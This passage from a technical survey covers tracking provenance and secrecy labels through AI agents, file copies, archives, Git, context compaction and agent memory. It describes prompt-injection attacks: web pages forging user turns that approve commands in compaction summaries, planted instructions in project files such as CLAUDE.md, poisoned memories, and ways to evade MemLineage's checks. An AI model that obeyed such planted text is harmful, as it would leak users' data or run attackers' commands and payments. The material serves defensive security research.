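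If Ana's request to summarise her notes becomes chain 41, `summary.md` gets the number 41, and an investigator can look up the text of that chain. Each query contains the whole conversation so far, so the captured text should include the notes, the web page and any instruction from Ana that was still in the conversation. This could help show whether the model failed to follow an instruction or the harness dropped it. AgentLoupe limits each captured piece to about 128 KiB and flags missing bytes, so the record of a long conversation may be incomplete.

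A chain can cover several queries. In one of the case studies, five exchanges with the model belonged to a single chain. When it does, the chain's number alone doesn't identify the query behind a file, and the investigator has to work that out from the order of the records.

Chain numbers don't combine the way Denning's labels do. If every process kept the numbers of all the files it had opened, most would soon have long lists. In AgentLoupe, a new prompt starts a new chain and records a link to the old one. An older number can't replace a newer one, and a number from one session can't overwrite a number from another, though AgentLoupe still records the attempted transfer. This keeps chains short enough to read. But a program would have to follow the recorded links as well as check the number on `summary.md`, or it would miss influences from earlier chains.

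AgentLoupe passes on a number when a process opens a file, whereas Agent-Warden does so only after a successful read. Passing it on at open can add needless links, because a program may open a file and read nothing. It should also help with mapped files, since a program normally has to open a file before mapping it. AgentLoupe would still miss changes made through the mapped memory, because they don't go through the write call it monitors.

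### AgentLoupe's cost and case studies

Bao and colleagues measured the slowdown with Claude Code on three tasks, averaging five runs. They also ran AgentSight and a version of AgentLoupe that captures traffic but doesn't pass numbers on.

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe, capture only | AgentLoupe, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| explore a repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| write a program | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
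| compile a program | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The complete version slowed tasks by at most 8%. The negative figure can't be a real speed-up, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Carrying the numbers raised the slowdown in the compiling task from roughly zero to 7.7%.

The researchers also report two case studies. In one, an agent followed a malicious request and left behind a program that the system's scheduler ran after the agent had finished. The program then opened a network connection. AgentLoupe linked the connection to the program's file and the file to the chain that had written it.

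In the other case, one session wrote a harmful instruction into a file that agents read when they start work on a project. A separate session later opened the file and followed the instruction while handling an ordinary request. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would have missed both links because the delays were too long for its time window and the later processes were outside the original process tree. Their conclusion follows from AgentSight's design, but they didn't confirm it by running AgentSight on the two cases.

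Two successful cases are also weak evidence of accuracy. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured the rate of false or missed links, which would require sessions where every true connection is already known. Without these rates, a chain number on a file is a good lead for an investigator, but it doesn't prove that the chain led to the file, and a missing number doesn't rule out the agent's involvement.

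AgentLoupe's numbers may not survive a restart, although Bao and colleagues write that the association doesn't decay with time. AgentLoupe keeps the numbers in eBPF maps, which are in memory and normally disappear at a restart. Its database would still contain the earlier records, but a program that opened `summary.md` after the restart would not receive the number 41.

AgentLoupe also has to recognise the traffic to number it, which it does by looking for keywords typical of OpenAI's and Anthropic's message formats. Someone has to attach AgentLoupe to the right encryption library for each harness. If a harness ran a model on the same computer and didn't encrypt the messages, AgentLoupe would capture nothing. Agent-Warden would still work, because it only requires identifying which process is the agent.

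The captured text is sensitive. AgentLoupe's database holds the full text of many conversations, including Ana's notes, so only people allowed to read all of them should have access to it. AgentLoupe and AgentSight also send their records to a language model for analysis. If that model runs on another company's servers, the query is a sink like any other. The records also contain the untrusted text that the agent read, so an instruction planted there could mislead the model that is checking for it.

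## Does a label survive when the file moves to another store?

Cui and colleagues keep their marks in kernel memory, where they can disappear. A label that has to last for months should therefore be stored on disk, and an extended attribute is the obvious place for it. This works well while `summary.md` stays on one file system, but a plain copy, a default archive and a Git commit all drop the attribute, usually without a warning.

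The table shows whether four kinds of Linux file metadata survive, according to the manuals for the standard tools. An access control list (ACL) names individual users and groups who may open a file, so it comes closest to a reader set. SELinux, a Linux security module, gives each file a context, a label that determines which programs may open it. The results apply when Ana or her agent runs the commands without administrator privileges.

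| Step | `user` attribute | SELinux context | ACL | `trusted` attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mv` within one file system | kept by default | kept by default | kept by default | kept by default |
| `mv` to another file system | kept by default | kept by default | kept by default | lost |
| `cp` | kept only with an option | kept only with an option | kept only with an option | lost |
| `tar`, packed and unpacked | kept only with an option | kept only with an option | kept only with an option | lost |
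| Git commit and clone | lost | lost | lost | lost |

The second row assumes that the new file system supports the metadata. If it doesn't, the metadata disappears.

### Moves and copies

Extended attributes belong to the inode, so a rename doesn't affect them. According to the GNU manual, `mv` moves a file to a different file system by copying it and then deleting the original. It always tries to copy the attributes too, but prints no warning if the destination doesn't support them. A move that appeared to succeed could therefore delete the only labelled version of `summary.md`.

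In a 2013 bug report to GNU, a user reported that `mv` silently dropped a file's attributes when moving it to a network share, and argued that it should refuse such a move. The manual still describes this behaviour, but it also lists a `--no-copy` option that makes the command fail if a rename isn't possible.

Copying is less reliable. The manual for GNU's *cp* lists several ways to request the attributes, and they differ in what happens when the copy of an attribute fails:

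| Command | Tries to copy attributes | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| `cp` | no | |
| `cp --preserve` | no, only permissions, ownership and times | |
| `cp -a` | yes | no message |
| `cp --preserve=all` | yes | a warning, unless the destination lacks support; the command still reports success |
| `cp --preserve=xattr` | yes | an error |

Only the last command is suitable for a security label, and even it can lose the label, because a version of `cp` built without attribute support ignores the option. A harness that relies on the label should read it back from the copy before it deletes the original.

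The gap has historical causes. A developer explained in a 2019 FreeBSD bug report that `cp` is much older than extended attributes on that system, and that the POSIX standard for the command doesn't mention them. Two versions of the same command on one computer can also give different results. DanielSmedegaardBuus (2021) reported in *Coreutils mv discards extended attributes when moving to a different volume* that GNU `mv` dropped attributes between volumes on macOS, while Apple's version kept them. An agent normally uses whichever version comes first in the user's search path.

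The `trusted` column shows that protecting a label can keep it from moving with the file. Ana's agent can't erase a `trusted` attribute, but according to the Linux manual pages, ordinary processes can't see one either. When Ana runs `cp`, `mv` or `tar`, the command finds no label to copy, so it reports no error. Her agent could therefore make an unlabeled version of `summary.md` just by copying it. Flume also keeps its labels in extended attributes, but it prevents this by not letting a process that has read secret data create a public file.

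Copying onto an existing file causes a different error. `cp` normally writes the new contents into the existing inode and leaves the old attributes in place. Suppose the shared file `team.md` has the label (everyone, trusted), and the agent copies `summary.md` over it. `team.md` now holds private text from an untrusted source, but its label still describes the old contents. To prevent this, the harness or the kernel has to update the label at every write.

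### Archives

GNU's *Extended File Attributes*, a chapter of the manual for the archiver `tar`, explains that `tar` ignores extended attributes by default. With the option `--xattrs`, it stores every attribute it can read. Whoever unpacks the archive must use the option too, and `tar` then restores only the `user` attributes unless they ask for others by name.

This caution is sensible because, as the chapter explains, a security attribute from one system can fail on another or mean something else there. A reader set has the same problem. If the label on `summary.md` lists the accounts `ana` and `ben`, `ben` may be a different person on the machine where someone unpacks the file. Labels that move between systems need names that mean the same thing on all of them, such as a company's staff identifiers.

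`tar` has separate options for preserving SELinux contexts and ACLs. Linuxtopia's *Archiving Files with tar*, a copy of an old Red Hat guide, demonstrates the SELinux option. The unpacked files keep the originals' web-content type. Without that option, they would have received the default type. In the same listing, the archive itself has the default type.

An archive doesn't automatically take on the labels of the files inside it. A program that checks only the archive's label before an upload could miss the label on `summary.md` inside it and let the file through. The archive's label should be the join of its members' labels, so if Ana and Ben may read one member and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read the whole archive.

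### Git

Git drops all of this metadata because its storage format has no place for it. According to Git's documentation, a blob holds a file's contents. A tree object lists the files in a directory, and each entry holds a mode, a type, a file name and a pointer to the contents, according to the chapter on Git's *tree objects*.

A contributor to the Git mailing list points out that the mode Git stores, though it looks like a set of Unix permissions, distinguishes only five types of item: ordinary files, executable files, symbolic links, directories and links to other repositories. A file that only Ana may read and a file that everyone may read are both ordinary files, so Git gives them the same mode. When someone clones the repository, their computer sets its own permissions on the new files.

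Everyone who can read the repository can therefore read any file committed to it. Deleting `summary.md` in a later commit doesn't change this, because Git keeps the contents of earlier versions. A label can survive only as content, such as a line at the top of the file or a second file that Ana commits beside it.

### How the destination's permissions take over

If the label is lost, the file's permissions may not protect it either, because the same permission bits can give different people access in a different folder.

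Suppose only Ana and Ben belong to a group called `launch`. The original `summary.md` belongs to that group, and its permissions let the owner read and write and the group read. Ana's agent copies it to a department folder configured so that new files take the folder's group, `staff`. According to the `cp` manual, a new copy starts with the source's permission bits, and the system's defaults may make them stricter. In this example they don't change, but the audience does:

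| | Original | Copy made with `cp` |
|---|---|---|
| Permission bits | owner reads and writes, group reads | the same |
| Group | `launch` | `staff` |
| Can Carla read it? | no | yes |

If the agent had moved the file with `mv` instead, it would still belong to `launch`, and Carla couldn't read it. Most users see moving and copying a file into a folder as equally safe ways to share it.

A file moved with `mv` keeps its SELinux context, while a copy made with plain `cp` gets the context that the policy gives to new files in the destination. With the `-Z` option, both commands apply the destination's default context. Administrators need this option when, for example, a web server can't read a page that someone moved out of a home directory, but using it also discards any restriction in the old context.

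Copying one file over another can expose its contents even when the folder has no special settings. When `cp` overwrites an existing file, it keeps that file's permissions unless the user asks otherwise. If everyone could read the old `team.md`, everyone can read the private text that the agent copied into it.

### Shared folders and cloud storage

When Docker mounts a folder from a Linux host, the container sees the same inodes as the host, so a label written on one side is visible on the other. Copying a file into the container's own storage creates a new inode, and the rules for copies apply. Docker can also change the SELinux context of a mounted folder to let a container use it, which changes the context on the host too.

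A network file system preserves a label only if both the client and the server support it. NFS, the usual network file system on Linux and Unix, added an optional field for security labels such as SELinux contexts in version 4.2, and a later extension added `user` attributes. The server may enforce the security labels itself or only store them and return them to clients. If it only stores them, every client that can mount the share must enforce them, because a client that ignores the labels still receives the file's contents.

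Object stores such as Amazon S3 don't have Linux inodes. S3 can keep names and values with each object if the uploading program supplies them, so a harness could translate its label into this metadata. But S3 wouldn't enforce an entry such as "readers: Ana, Ben". Access would still depend on the store's own policies, and a public storage area would serve the object to anyone who requested it.

Cloud drives such as Google Drive and OneDrive normally give a file the sharing settings of the folder it is placed in. If Ana's agent uploads `summary.md` to a folder she shares with Carla, Carla can open the new copy, whatever the permissions were on Ana's laptop. This suits people, who usually choose a folder because of who can see it, but an agent may choose one because its name matches the task.

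### Marks and labels in desktop products

Windows and macOS already mark some files by origin. Windows stores its mark, called the Mark of the Web, in an alternate data stream, a second set of bytes that the NTFS file system keeps under the same file name. Browsers add the mark to downloads, and programs such as Word then open the file with restrictions. File systems common on USB sticks, such as exFAT, have no alternate streams, so a file copied to one loses the mark. Files extracted from a marked archive get the mark only if the unpacking program copies it to them.

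macOS stores its equivalent, a quarantine mark, in an extended attribute, so a tool that drops attributes also drops the warning. Recent versions of macOS add a second attribute, `com.apple.provenance`, which appears to identify the application that created or changed the file.

These marks are much weaker than an integrity label. They follow a downloaded file but don't spread to new files that a program derives from it. Files downloaded from the command line also often lack them. When Ana's agent fetches the web page and writes `summary.md`, the operating system would normally treat the summary as an ordinary local file and leave it unmarked.

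Sensitivity labels in Microsoft 365 are closer to reader sets. An organisation defines and ranks labels such as "Confidential", and Office stores a document's label inside the document. The label therefore survives a rename, a copy, an archive and a Git commit, as long as the bytes stay the same. Someone who can edit the document with another program can remove the label, unless it also encrypts the contents. Only accounts that the organisation has authorised can open an encrypted document, wherever it is stored.

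When Microsoft 365 Copilot drafts a new document from files with these labels in a supported Office application, the draft takes the highest-ranked label among them. This is useful, but a ranking can't always express Denning's join. Suppose one source is only for the personnel department and another is only for the finance department, and the finance label ranks higher. The draft gets the finance label, so finance staff can read what came from the personnel file. Only people who belong to both departments should be able to read the draft, and there may be none. An organisation could avoid this by defining a combined label for every such pair, but the number of labels would grow quickly.

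Inheritance also ends when the content leaves the supported applications. If a coding agent reads a labelled Word document and writes `summary.md`, the plain text file has no Office metadata to hold the label. The harness would have to read the document's label and translate it.

### File taint on Android phones

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) tracks private data through Android apps, including data saved to files. An app might read the phone's location, save it, and send it to an advertiser the next day. To catch this, TaintDroid stores a taint tag in each file's extended attributes. It updates the tag when an app writes to the file and applies it to any data an app later reads from the file.

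Android's file system at the time, YAFFS2, had no extended attributes, so the researchers first had to add them. They also had to reformat the phone's removable card with ext2, a Linux file system that supports these attributes.

One tag covers the entire file, though it can hold up to 32 kinds of taint, such as location or contacts. If an app saves the phone's location and a game score in the same file, the score counts as location data when the app reads it back. Enck and colleagues acknowledge these false positives and mention finer tags as an alternative that would use more memory and time. The coarse tag helped with the address book, because one tag on the database file marked every contact read from it.

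*TaintDroid* tested 30 popular apps and found 105 network connections that carried tainted data, of which 37 were clearly legitimate. Half of the apps sent the phone's location to advertising servers. The researchers inspected the messages and found no false alarms, but without the apps' source code they couldn't rule out missed flows. These results cover the entire system, so they don't measure how well the file tags worked alone. The paper reports that tracking slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 14%, while the later journal version reports 32%.

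Apps could not tamper with the tags because TaintDroid controlled the code they could run. The apps ran in an interpreter that could add taint but had no function to clear it. Ordinary compiled code could have bypassed the interpreter, so TaintDroid stopped apps from loading their own compiled libraries, which only about 5% of popular free apps included.

A coding agent would be much less useful under that restriction, because it constantly runs compiled programs such as Git and build tools. Its harness has to protect the attribute through the kernel or a separate account instead. TaintDroid also became obsolete when Android replaced the interpreter in 2014.

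TaintDroid follows data only as far as the phone's network connection. There it logs the taint, the app and the destination, but the receiving server gets the data without the tag.

### Carrying labels between machines

A label can survive a transfer to another computer if that computer can interpret the label and be trusted to enforce it. *Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières, 2008) presents DStar, a system for computers whose owners don't fully trust each other. The paper's running example is PayMaxx, a payroll company where a flaw in the web application let an attacker download the tax forms of 100,000 users.

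A DStar label is a set of categories. A secrecy category restricts who may receive a message, and an integrity category restricts who may have sent it. Data combined from two private sources carries the secrecy categories of both, so fewer recipients are allowed, just as when two reader sets are intersected.

Each computer runs an exporter, the only process that sends and receives DStar messages over the network. The sending exporter translates the local operating system's labels into DStar categories, and the receiving exporter translates them back into local labels. The exporters still need a way to check whether they can trust each other.

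Suppose Ana's computer creates a secrecy category $x$ for material that only she and Ben may read, and her agent wants to send `summary.md` to a storage server $B$. Let $T_B$ be the set of categories whose owners trust the server's exporter. The network itself has an empty label, because anyone might be listening. Ana's exporter may send a message with label $L_M$ only if

$$L_M \sqsubseteq_{T_B} \{\}$$

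The subscript removes the categories in $T_B$ from both sides before the comparison. If $T_B$ contains $x$, $L_M = \{x\}$ reduces to the empty set and the exporter can send the message. If $T_B$ doesn't contain $x$, the left side is still $\{x\}$, which isn't allowed to flow to an empty label, so the exporter can't send the message.

Ana's exporter grants this trust with a signed certificate that names the server's public key and has an expiry date. The name of category $x$ contains the public key of the exporter that created it, so any computer can check the certificate without relying on a central authority or contacting another computer. Avoiding that contact matters because even a request for credentials could reveal that someone was about to send private data.

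Secrecy requires the sender to trust the recipient, but integrity requires the reverse. If a message carries an integrity category, the receiving exporter checks that the sender has the right to claim it, so a stranger's computer can send Ana a file but can't mark it as trusted by her company. A storage service needs to support both checks to handle `summary.md` correctly.

After `summary.md` arrives, the server's operating system has to enforce the label. HiStar and Flume can do this because their labels work in much the same way. DStar also runs on ordinary Linux, but Zeldovich and colleagues state that all the software on such a computer must be trusted to follow the rules. A commercial cloud drive could in principle run an exporter, but Ana would still rely on the provider's software to keep Carla out. Letting the certificate expire would stop new transfers but would not remove a copy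 the server already has.

### Choosing a way to carry the label

Few stores offer anything like DStar, so a harness usually has to use a simpler way to carry the label. It could use file attributes, metadata embedded in the document, or a sidecar, which is a second file such as `summary.md.label`. It could also record labels in a central register that identifies each file by its hash, a short value computed from all its bytes. The harness could sign the label as well.

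Two existing formats provide signed statements about files. An in-toto attestation, which comes from software security, identifies files by their hashes and contains signed claims about them, such as how they were built. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is mainly for media. Its signed record can describe how an image was made or edited and which earlier works went into it. The record is usually embedded in the file and moves with it.

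| Carrier | Who can remove or forge the label | Effect of one changed byte in the contents | What the receiving system must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `user` attribute | anyone who can write to the file | none | store the attribute and check it |
| `trusted` attribute | an administrator; any reader can make an unlabelled copy | none | also label copies and derived files |
| embedded metadata | anyone who can edit the file | none, if the byte is outside the metadata | read the label before releasing the contents |
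| sidecar | anyone who can write to both files or their folder | none, unless the sidecar contains a hash | keep the two files together |
| register keyed by hash | whoever controls the register; changing the file avoids a match | the register no longer recognises the file | restrict files that the register doesn't know |
| signed attestation | anyone can remove it; only a holder of the key can forge it | the attestation no longer applies | check the hash, the signature and the signer's authority |

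When one byte of a file changes, the file should keep its reader set but stop counting as trusted. If someone adds a full stop to `summary.md`, the file still contains Ana's notes, so the same people should be allowed to read it. A label stored as an attribute stays on the file after this edit, but a label tied to the file's hash is lost because the hash no longer matches. Losing the label is correct for trust. If someone changes one digit in a file that Ana has checked, an attribute would still mark the file as trusted. The `cp` command also has an option to copy a file's attributes without its contents, which would put one file's label on another file's text.

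It therefore makes sense to use both. An attribute or embedded label can carry the reader set, and a signed attestation can vouch for integrity. Let $h$ be the hash in the attestation and $f$ the file that arrives. The receiving system should accept the claim that $f$ is trusted only if

$$H(f) = h \quad \text{and the signature on } (h, \text{trusted}) \text{ is valid}$$

where $H$ computes the hash. It also needs a list of signers who may make that claim. If either check fails, the system treats the file as untrusted, so removing the attestation gains an attacker nothing. For a reader set, removal does help the attacker unless the receiving system limits every unlabelled file to the person who uploaded it. Few companies could turn that rule on for a shared drive that already holds years of unlabelled documents.

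A file's hash can also change without anyone editing the file. Git can convert line endings when it writes files on Windows, and a cloud drive may convert a document to its own format. The text looks the same to Ana, but the bytes have changed, so the hash in the register or attestation no longer matches the file.

Short files also cause problems for a register. Suppose one of Ana's private files records whether a client has signed, and contains only the word "no". Every other file that contains only "no" has the same hash. If the register joins their labels, it restricts thousands of harmless files, and if it uses the loosest label, it exposes the private one. Anyone allowed to query the register could also submit the hash of a guess and learn whether a private file with that content exists. The register could distinguish identical files by storing each file's location with its hash, but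 then a moved file would need a new entry.

Signing needs a key that the agent can't use. If the harness keeps the key in a file that Ana's account can read, a misled agent can read it too and sign any label. A separate account or a hardware key store would stop the agent from copying the key, but the service that uses the key must still reject labels the agent has made up. A signature also doesn't correct a wrong label, such as the "everyone, trusted" that a harness might give the output of `make-summary`.

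## Does a label survive when a model rewrites or remembers the content?

A label tied to a file's hash no longer matches the file once a single byte changes. Comparing the new text with the old one often fails to show the connection too, because a model can change every byte of a text and keep its meaning. Agents constantly restate text, for example when they summarise their own conversations to save space or write notes for later sessions to load. A label survives these steps only if the harness records what the model had read when it wrote the new text.

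Suppose the web page that Ana's agent fetched tells readers to send finished summaries to an outside address. The sentence can turn into the agent's own note:

| Step | What the text contains | Author on record |
|---|---|---|
| the agent fetches the page | a request to send summaries to the address | the web page |
| the agent saves a note | a reminder that summaries also go to the address | the agent |
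| a session next month loads the note | the same reminder | the agent, or even Ana |

Researchers call it laundering when content passes through a step that doesn't preserve its label. This can happen without any malfunction, as when an agent writes an accurate note that doesn't show the idea came from a stranger.

### Forged lines in conversation summaries

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation nears that limit, the harness has a model summarise the earlier turns and replaces them with the summary. Developers call this compaction. Each original message has a role, a crude form of provenance that shows whether the text came from the user, the model or a tool. Compaction merges messages with different roles into a single message.

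A harness that labels whole conversations, as FIDES does, could give a summary the label of the conversation it summarizes with no extra work, but most harnesses record only the role of each message.

In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested how nine open-source coding harnesses handle message roles when a model summarises the conversation. Five of them join the messages into a single string, with a short text label in front of each, before passing it to the summarising model. These harnesses don't escape matching labels inside files or web pages, so an attacker can write a line on a web page that looks just like a user turn, and the model copies it into the summary as one of the user's instructions. The other four pass separate messages whose roles the attacker's text can't affect.

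| Harnesses | What the summarising model receives | Forged line recorded as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Cline, Aider, OpenHands | one string with text labels | 87–100% |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | separate messages with roles | 0% |

In the second group, the forged line often survived, but the summary attributed it to a document. Most of the tests used each harness's real summarising prompt on an invented conversation, without running the product. A language model judged which source the summary attributed the line to, and a model from a different family agreed on all 18 sampled cases. Conversation length did not affect the laundering, up to about 908,000 tokens.

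According to the forged line, the user had already approved certain commands. A simple test agent with no approval prompts ran the attacker's command almost every time after a short conversation, but in only about 20% to 40% of runs after a full-length one. The agent was more likely to run the command when the forged approval was prominent in the summary, and less likely when the summary still contained the agent's earlier check of the suspicious page.

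Dabirsiaghi also ran the whole attack in the real pi program. The agent ran the command in about half of the attack sessions and in none of the control sessions, which used the same page without the forged line.

Telling the summarising model to ignore injected text stopped only 13% to 25% of the laundering. The harness still has the user's real messages, so ordinary code can compare them with every statement the summary attributes to the user and relabel those it can't match. This check caught 77% of the laundering and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate content. The simplest fix is to prevent the forgery by escaping the text labels or keeping the roles separate.

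### When the summary counts as the user's request

Keeping the roles separate protects what goes into the summary, but the harness must also give the summary a role. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex. In every one, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. The code of eight more harnesses does the same, including Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, whose summaries credited no forged lines to the user in Dabirsiaghi's test. The results are compatible because Dabirsiaghi counted a line only if the summary credited it to the user. A summary may correctly attribute a line to a web page and still reach the next program under Ana's name.

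Compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary, can affect programs that work out an agent's permissions from the user's request. In Progent, for example, a model reads the request and writes a list of permitted tool calls, such as a payment to a particular account. Progent's own integrations write this list once per session. With the list fixed, agents completed the second task in only 7 of 60 two-task sessions, so Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new list for each request, which raised the figure to 41. After compaction, however, the summary is in the place where Progent normally reads the request.

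The researchers tested which part of the summary mattered by giving Progent five versions of the "request" in simulated banking tasks. The agent had read data in which an attacker had planted an instruction to send money.

| Text in the place of the request | Permissions grew | List named the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| a request to continue, alone | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| the user's own request, repeated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
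| the summary without the attacker's text | 9 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| the full summary | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| a request to continue, with the full summary as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The last two rows use the same summary, so the difference comes from the role that the harness gave it. Leaving out the account number doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers used a prompt that suppressed such details, the resulting list often didn't restrict the recipient and still allowed the attacker's transfer in 41% of banking runs.

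GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries in that test. Newer models were better at noticing planted instructions. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 flagged them in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address, and the lists then rarely included that account or address. But both models rarely flagged an account number that the attacker had written as ordinary data.

In one set of sessions, the user gave the landlord's account number, and the agent then read a notice that stated a different one. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When GPT-4o wrote the list from the summary, it allowed a payment to the notice's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). GPT-5.5 allowed it in 59% of cases. Neither model allowed that payment when it worked from the user's own words. An agent running on GPT-5.4 mini then made the wrong payment in 33 of 80 runs.

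The same could happen to Ana's file. If she asks her agent to share `summary.md` with Ben, and the web page gives another address as a project contact, the compacted conversation may list both addresses without showing which one she chose.

### Why the wording can't identify the author

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any program that has to decide from the text alone. Let $P_L$ be the probability distribution of the text the program reads when a legitimate source wrote a particular record in it, and $P_A$ the distribution when an attacker did. Let $p_L$ and $p_A$ be the probabilities that the program accepts the record's value in each case. Then

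$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

If the attacker's notice looks exactly like a real one, the distance is 0, and a program that accepts 95% of real notices also accepts 95% of the forged ones. A better prompt or a stronger model can't change this, because the missing fact isn't in the text. A planted instruction is easier to catch because landlords' notices don't normally contain instructions to a language model.

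A planted instruction may look harmless once a model has reworded it. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, had language models score memory entries for malice and blocked those above a threshold. The only threshold that stopped every attack laundered this way also blocked every legitimate action. The strictest tested threshold that let all legitimate actions through also let through 26% of the attacks. The test used 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions, so the figures are rough, but no threshold came close to separating the two groups.

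Secrecy labels can also get lost when a model rewords the content. A paraphrase of `notes.md` may share no phrase with the original, so a search for matching text won't show that the paraphrase should stay between Ana and Ben. NeuroTaint, the tracker from *Ghost in the Agent*, looks for links in meaning across sessions, but only after the agent has acted.

### Keeping the user's own words

To fix this, Fei and colleagues propose that the agent continue to read the summary while Progent receives only the messages the user actually sent.

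When a message arrives from the user, the harness computes a short authentication code from the text, its position in the session and a secret key. At compaction, it copies the user's messages unchanged and computes another code for the whole ordered list. Before Progent reads the messages, a gate checks every code and compares the length of the list with the number of messages received. If someone has altered, replayed, reordered or removed a message, Progent gets nothing and permits no tool calls. An attacker can therefore stop the agent's work but can't add permissions.

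In 40 attacked runs without the gate, 18 permission lists included the attacker's account or address, and 7 attacks succeeded. With the gate, no list included either one, and no attack succeeded while the agent was reading the summary. The agent also completed 13 tasks instead of 9, and 19 when the harness gave it the summary as a tool result. Without any compaction, it completed 27. In 608 trials of eight kinds of attack on the gate itself, none of the attacker's text got through.

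OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex in October 2026. Codex's reviewer, a model that judges risky actions, now treats summaries as the assistant's words, not the user's. The researchers built a filter on the same principle, and it matched the gate as long as the records stayed inside one process. When they passed through a session or memory file that the agent could edit, the filter accepted old user messages that the attacker had replayed. The authentication codes prevent this as long as the agent can't reach the key.

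The gate has not yet run in a production harness. It can't help if Ana tells the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives, because her own words then don't include the account number. It protects only the permission list, so a file that the agent writes after compaction still needs the label of everything that went into the summary.

### Notes that a later session loads

Unlike compaction, which happens within a session, memory carries text from one session to the next. The memory may be an ordinary file. Claude Code, for example, loads a project's `CLAUDE.md` file as a message from the user, and Fei and colleagues point out that an agent can edit this file. If Ana's agent saves the reminder about the outside address there, the next session will load it as a message from Ana.

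Many agents have a model condense what happened in a session into a few short memories. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the part that triggers an action can survive this step, while the suspicious wording and the record of the source disappear. It proposes that a memory may preserve information from a source but never gain more authority than the source had. If a memory $m$ draws on sources $s_1$ to $s_n$, this means

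$$\text{authority}(m) \le \min_i\, \text{authority}(s_i)$$

This applies the integrity half of Denning's join when the agent saves a memory. The hard part is knowing what $s_1$ to $s_n$ were.

### How MemLineage records ancestry

*MemLineage* describes a memory store that keeps a list of parents for each entry, which are the earlier entries that were in the model's context when it wrote the new one. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the entry. Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number means less trust. A new entry $c$ gets the level

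$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p\,:\,w(p,c) > \tau} \text{trust}(p)$$

where $w(p,c)$ is the weight of parent $p$ and $\tau$ is a threshold set by the administrator. An entry thus becomes as untrusted as the worst parent with a weight above the threshold.

The weights can come from three methods. The coarse method gives every listed parent a weight of 1. Another uses a second language model to estimate each parent's influence. The third uses the model's attention weights, which Xu and colleagues showed are an unreliable guide.

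If the second model's estimates fall with each rewrite, a label can fade out. In one of the tests, the weights started at 0.9 and fell by 30% at each step:

| Rewrite | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. The entry then has no parent above the threshold, so MemLineage treats it as trusted. This default, which the paper calls conservative, is the less safe choice because an attacker can gain trust by making an entry's parentage unclear.

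Cryptography protects the record from later changes. Each writer signs its entries, and the signature covers the text, the parents and the trust level. MemLineage also adds every entry to an append-only log, where a deletion leaves a visible trace. The agent's note about the outside address would still have a valid signature, because the agent really wrote it.

When the agent requests a sensitive action, such as sending an email, MemLineage finds the memory entries that the call's arguments refer to and checks their trust levels. The administrator can also specify which sources may supply each argument, for example by letting an untrusted page supply the text of an email but not the recipient. If the check fails, MemLineage can refuse the call, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again, or replace the argument with a value from a trusted source.

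### MemLineage's tests and failures

The main test compared MemLineage with a store that had only signatures:

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| an outsider adds an entry without a recognised key | succeeds | fails | fails |
| the agent signs and stores a poisoned entry | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| the agent summarises an untrusted source | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

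A script simulated both the agent and the attacker, so each cell shows whether the mechanism works in one fixed case. The tests with real models were small. In one, an agent summarised an untrusted document, then was tested in a later session. Without MemLineage, it took the harmful action in 5 of 20 runs with GPT-5.3-Codex and 2 of 10 with GPT-5.4 mini. With MemLineage, it never did. Another test used six AgentDojo banking cases and an agent set up to trust tool output too readily. All six attacks succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with MemLineage. Storing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds.

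The researchers also found three ways around their own design. The agent could save an entry without listing its untrusted parent, the parent's weight could fall just below the threshold, or a long chain of rewrites could gradually reduce the weight. Stricter settings stopped all three, but the one that refuses any sensitive action based on an entry with no recorded parent also blocked one of four harmless tasks. In that task, the agent followed an instruction that the user had saved directly.

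MemLineage tracks trust and leaves secrecy to other systems. If Ana's agent summarizes `notes.md` into a memory, the entry doesn't record that only she and Ben may read that content.

### One label per session or per item

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating-system layer for agents that gives each memory item its own taint. In the paper's example, a team of agents reviews and deploys code. A stranger's comment on a proposed change contains a hidden instruction, which ends up in a reviewing agent's summary. A later agent retrieves the summary as trusted and deploys malicious code. If the summary had its own taint, the later agent could still rely on the rest of the memory. The paper mainly contributes a design and a security analysis, so it doesn't settle how well such labels work in practice.

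One label for the whole session misses no influence, as long as the harness labels everything that enters the conversation. But every note that the agent saves then takes that label, so over-tainting spreads from one session to the next. Suppose 5% of a memory's items are untrusted and each session loads ten items at random. The share of sessions that start untrusted is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

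Everything those sessions save is untrusted too. Once 40% of the items are untrusted, over 99% of sessions start as untrusted, so the label is no longer useful for telling sessions apart.

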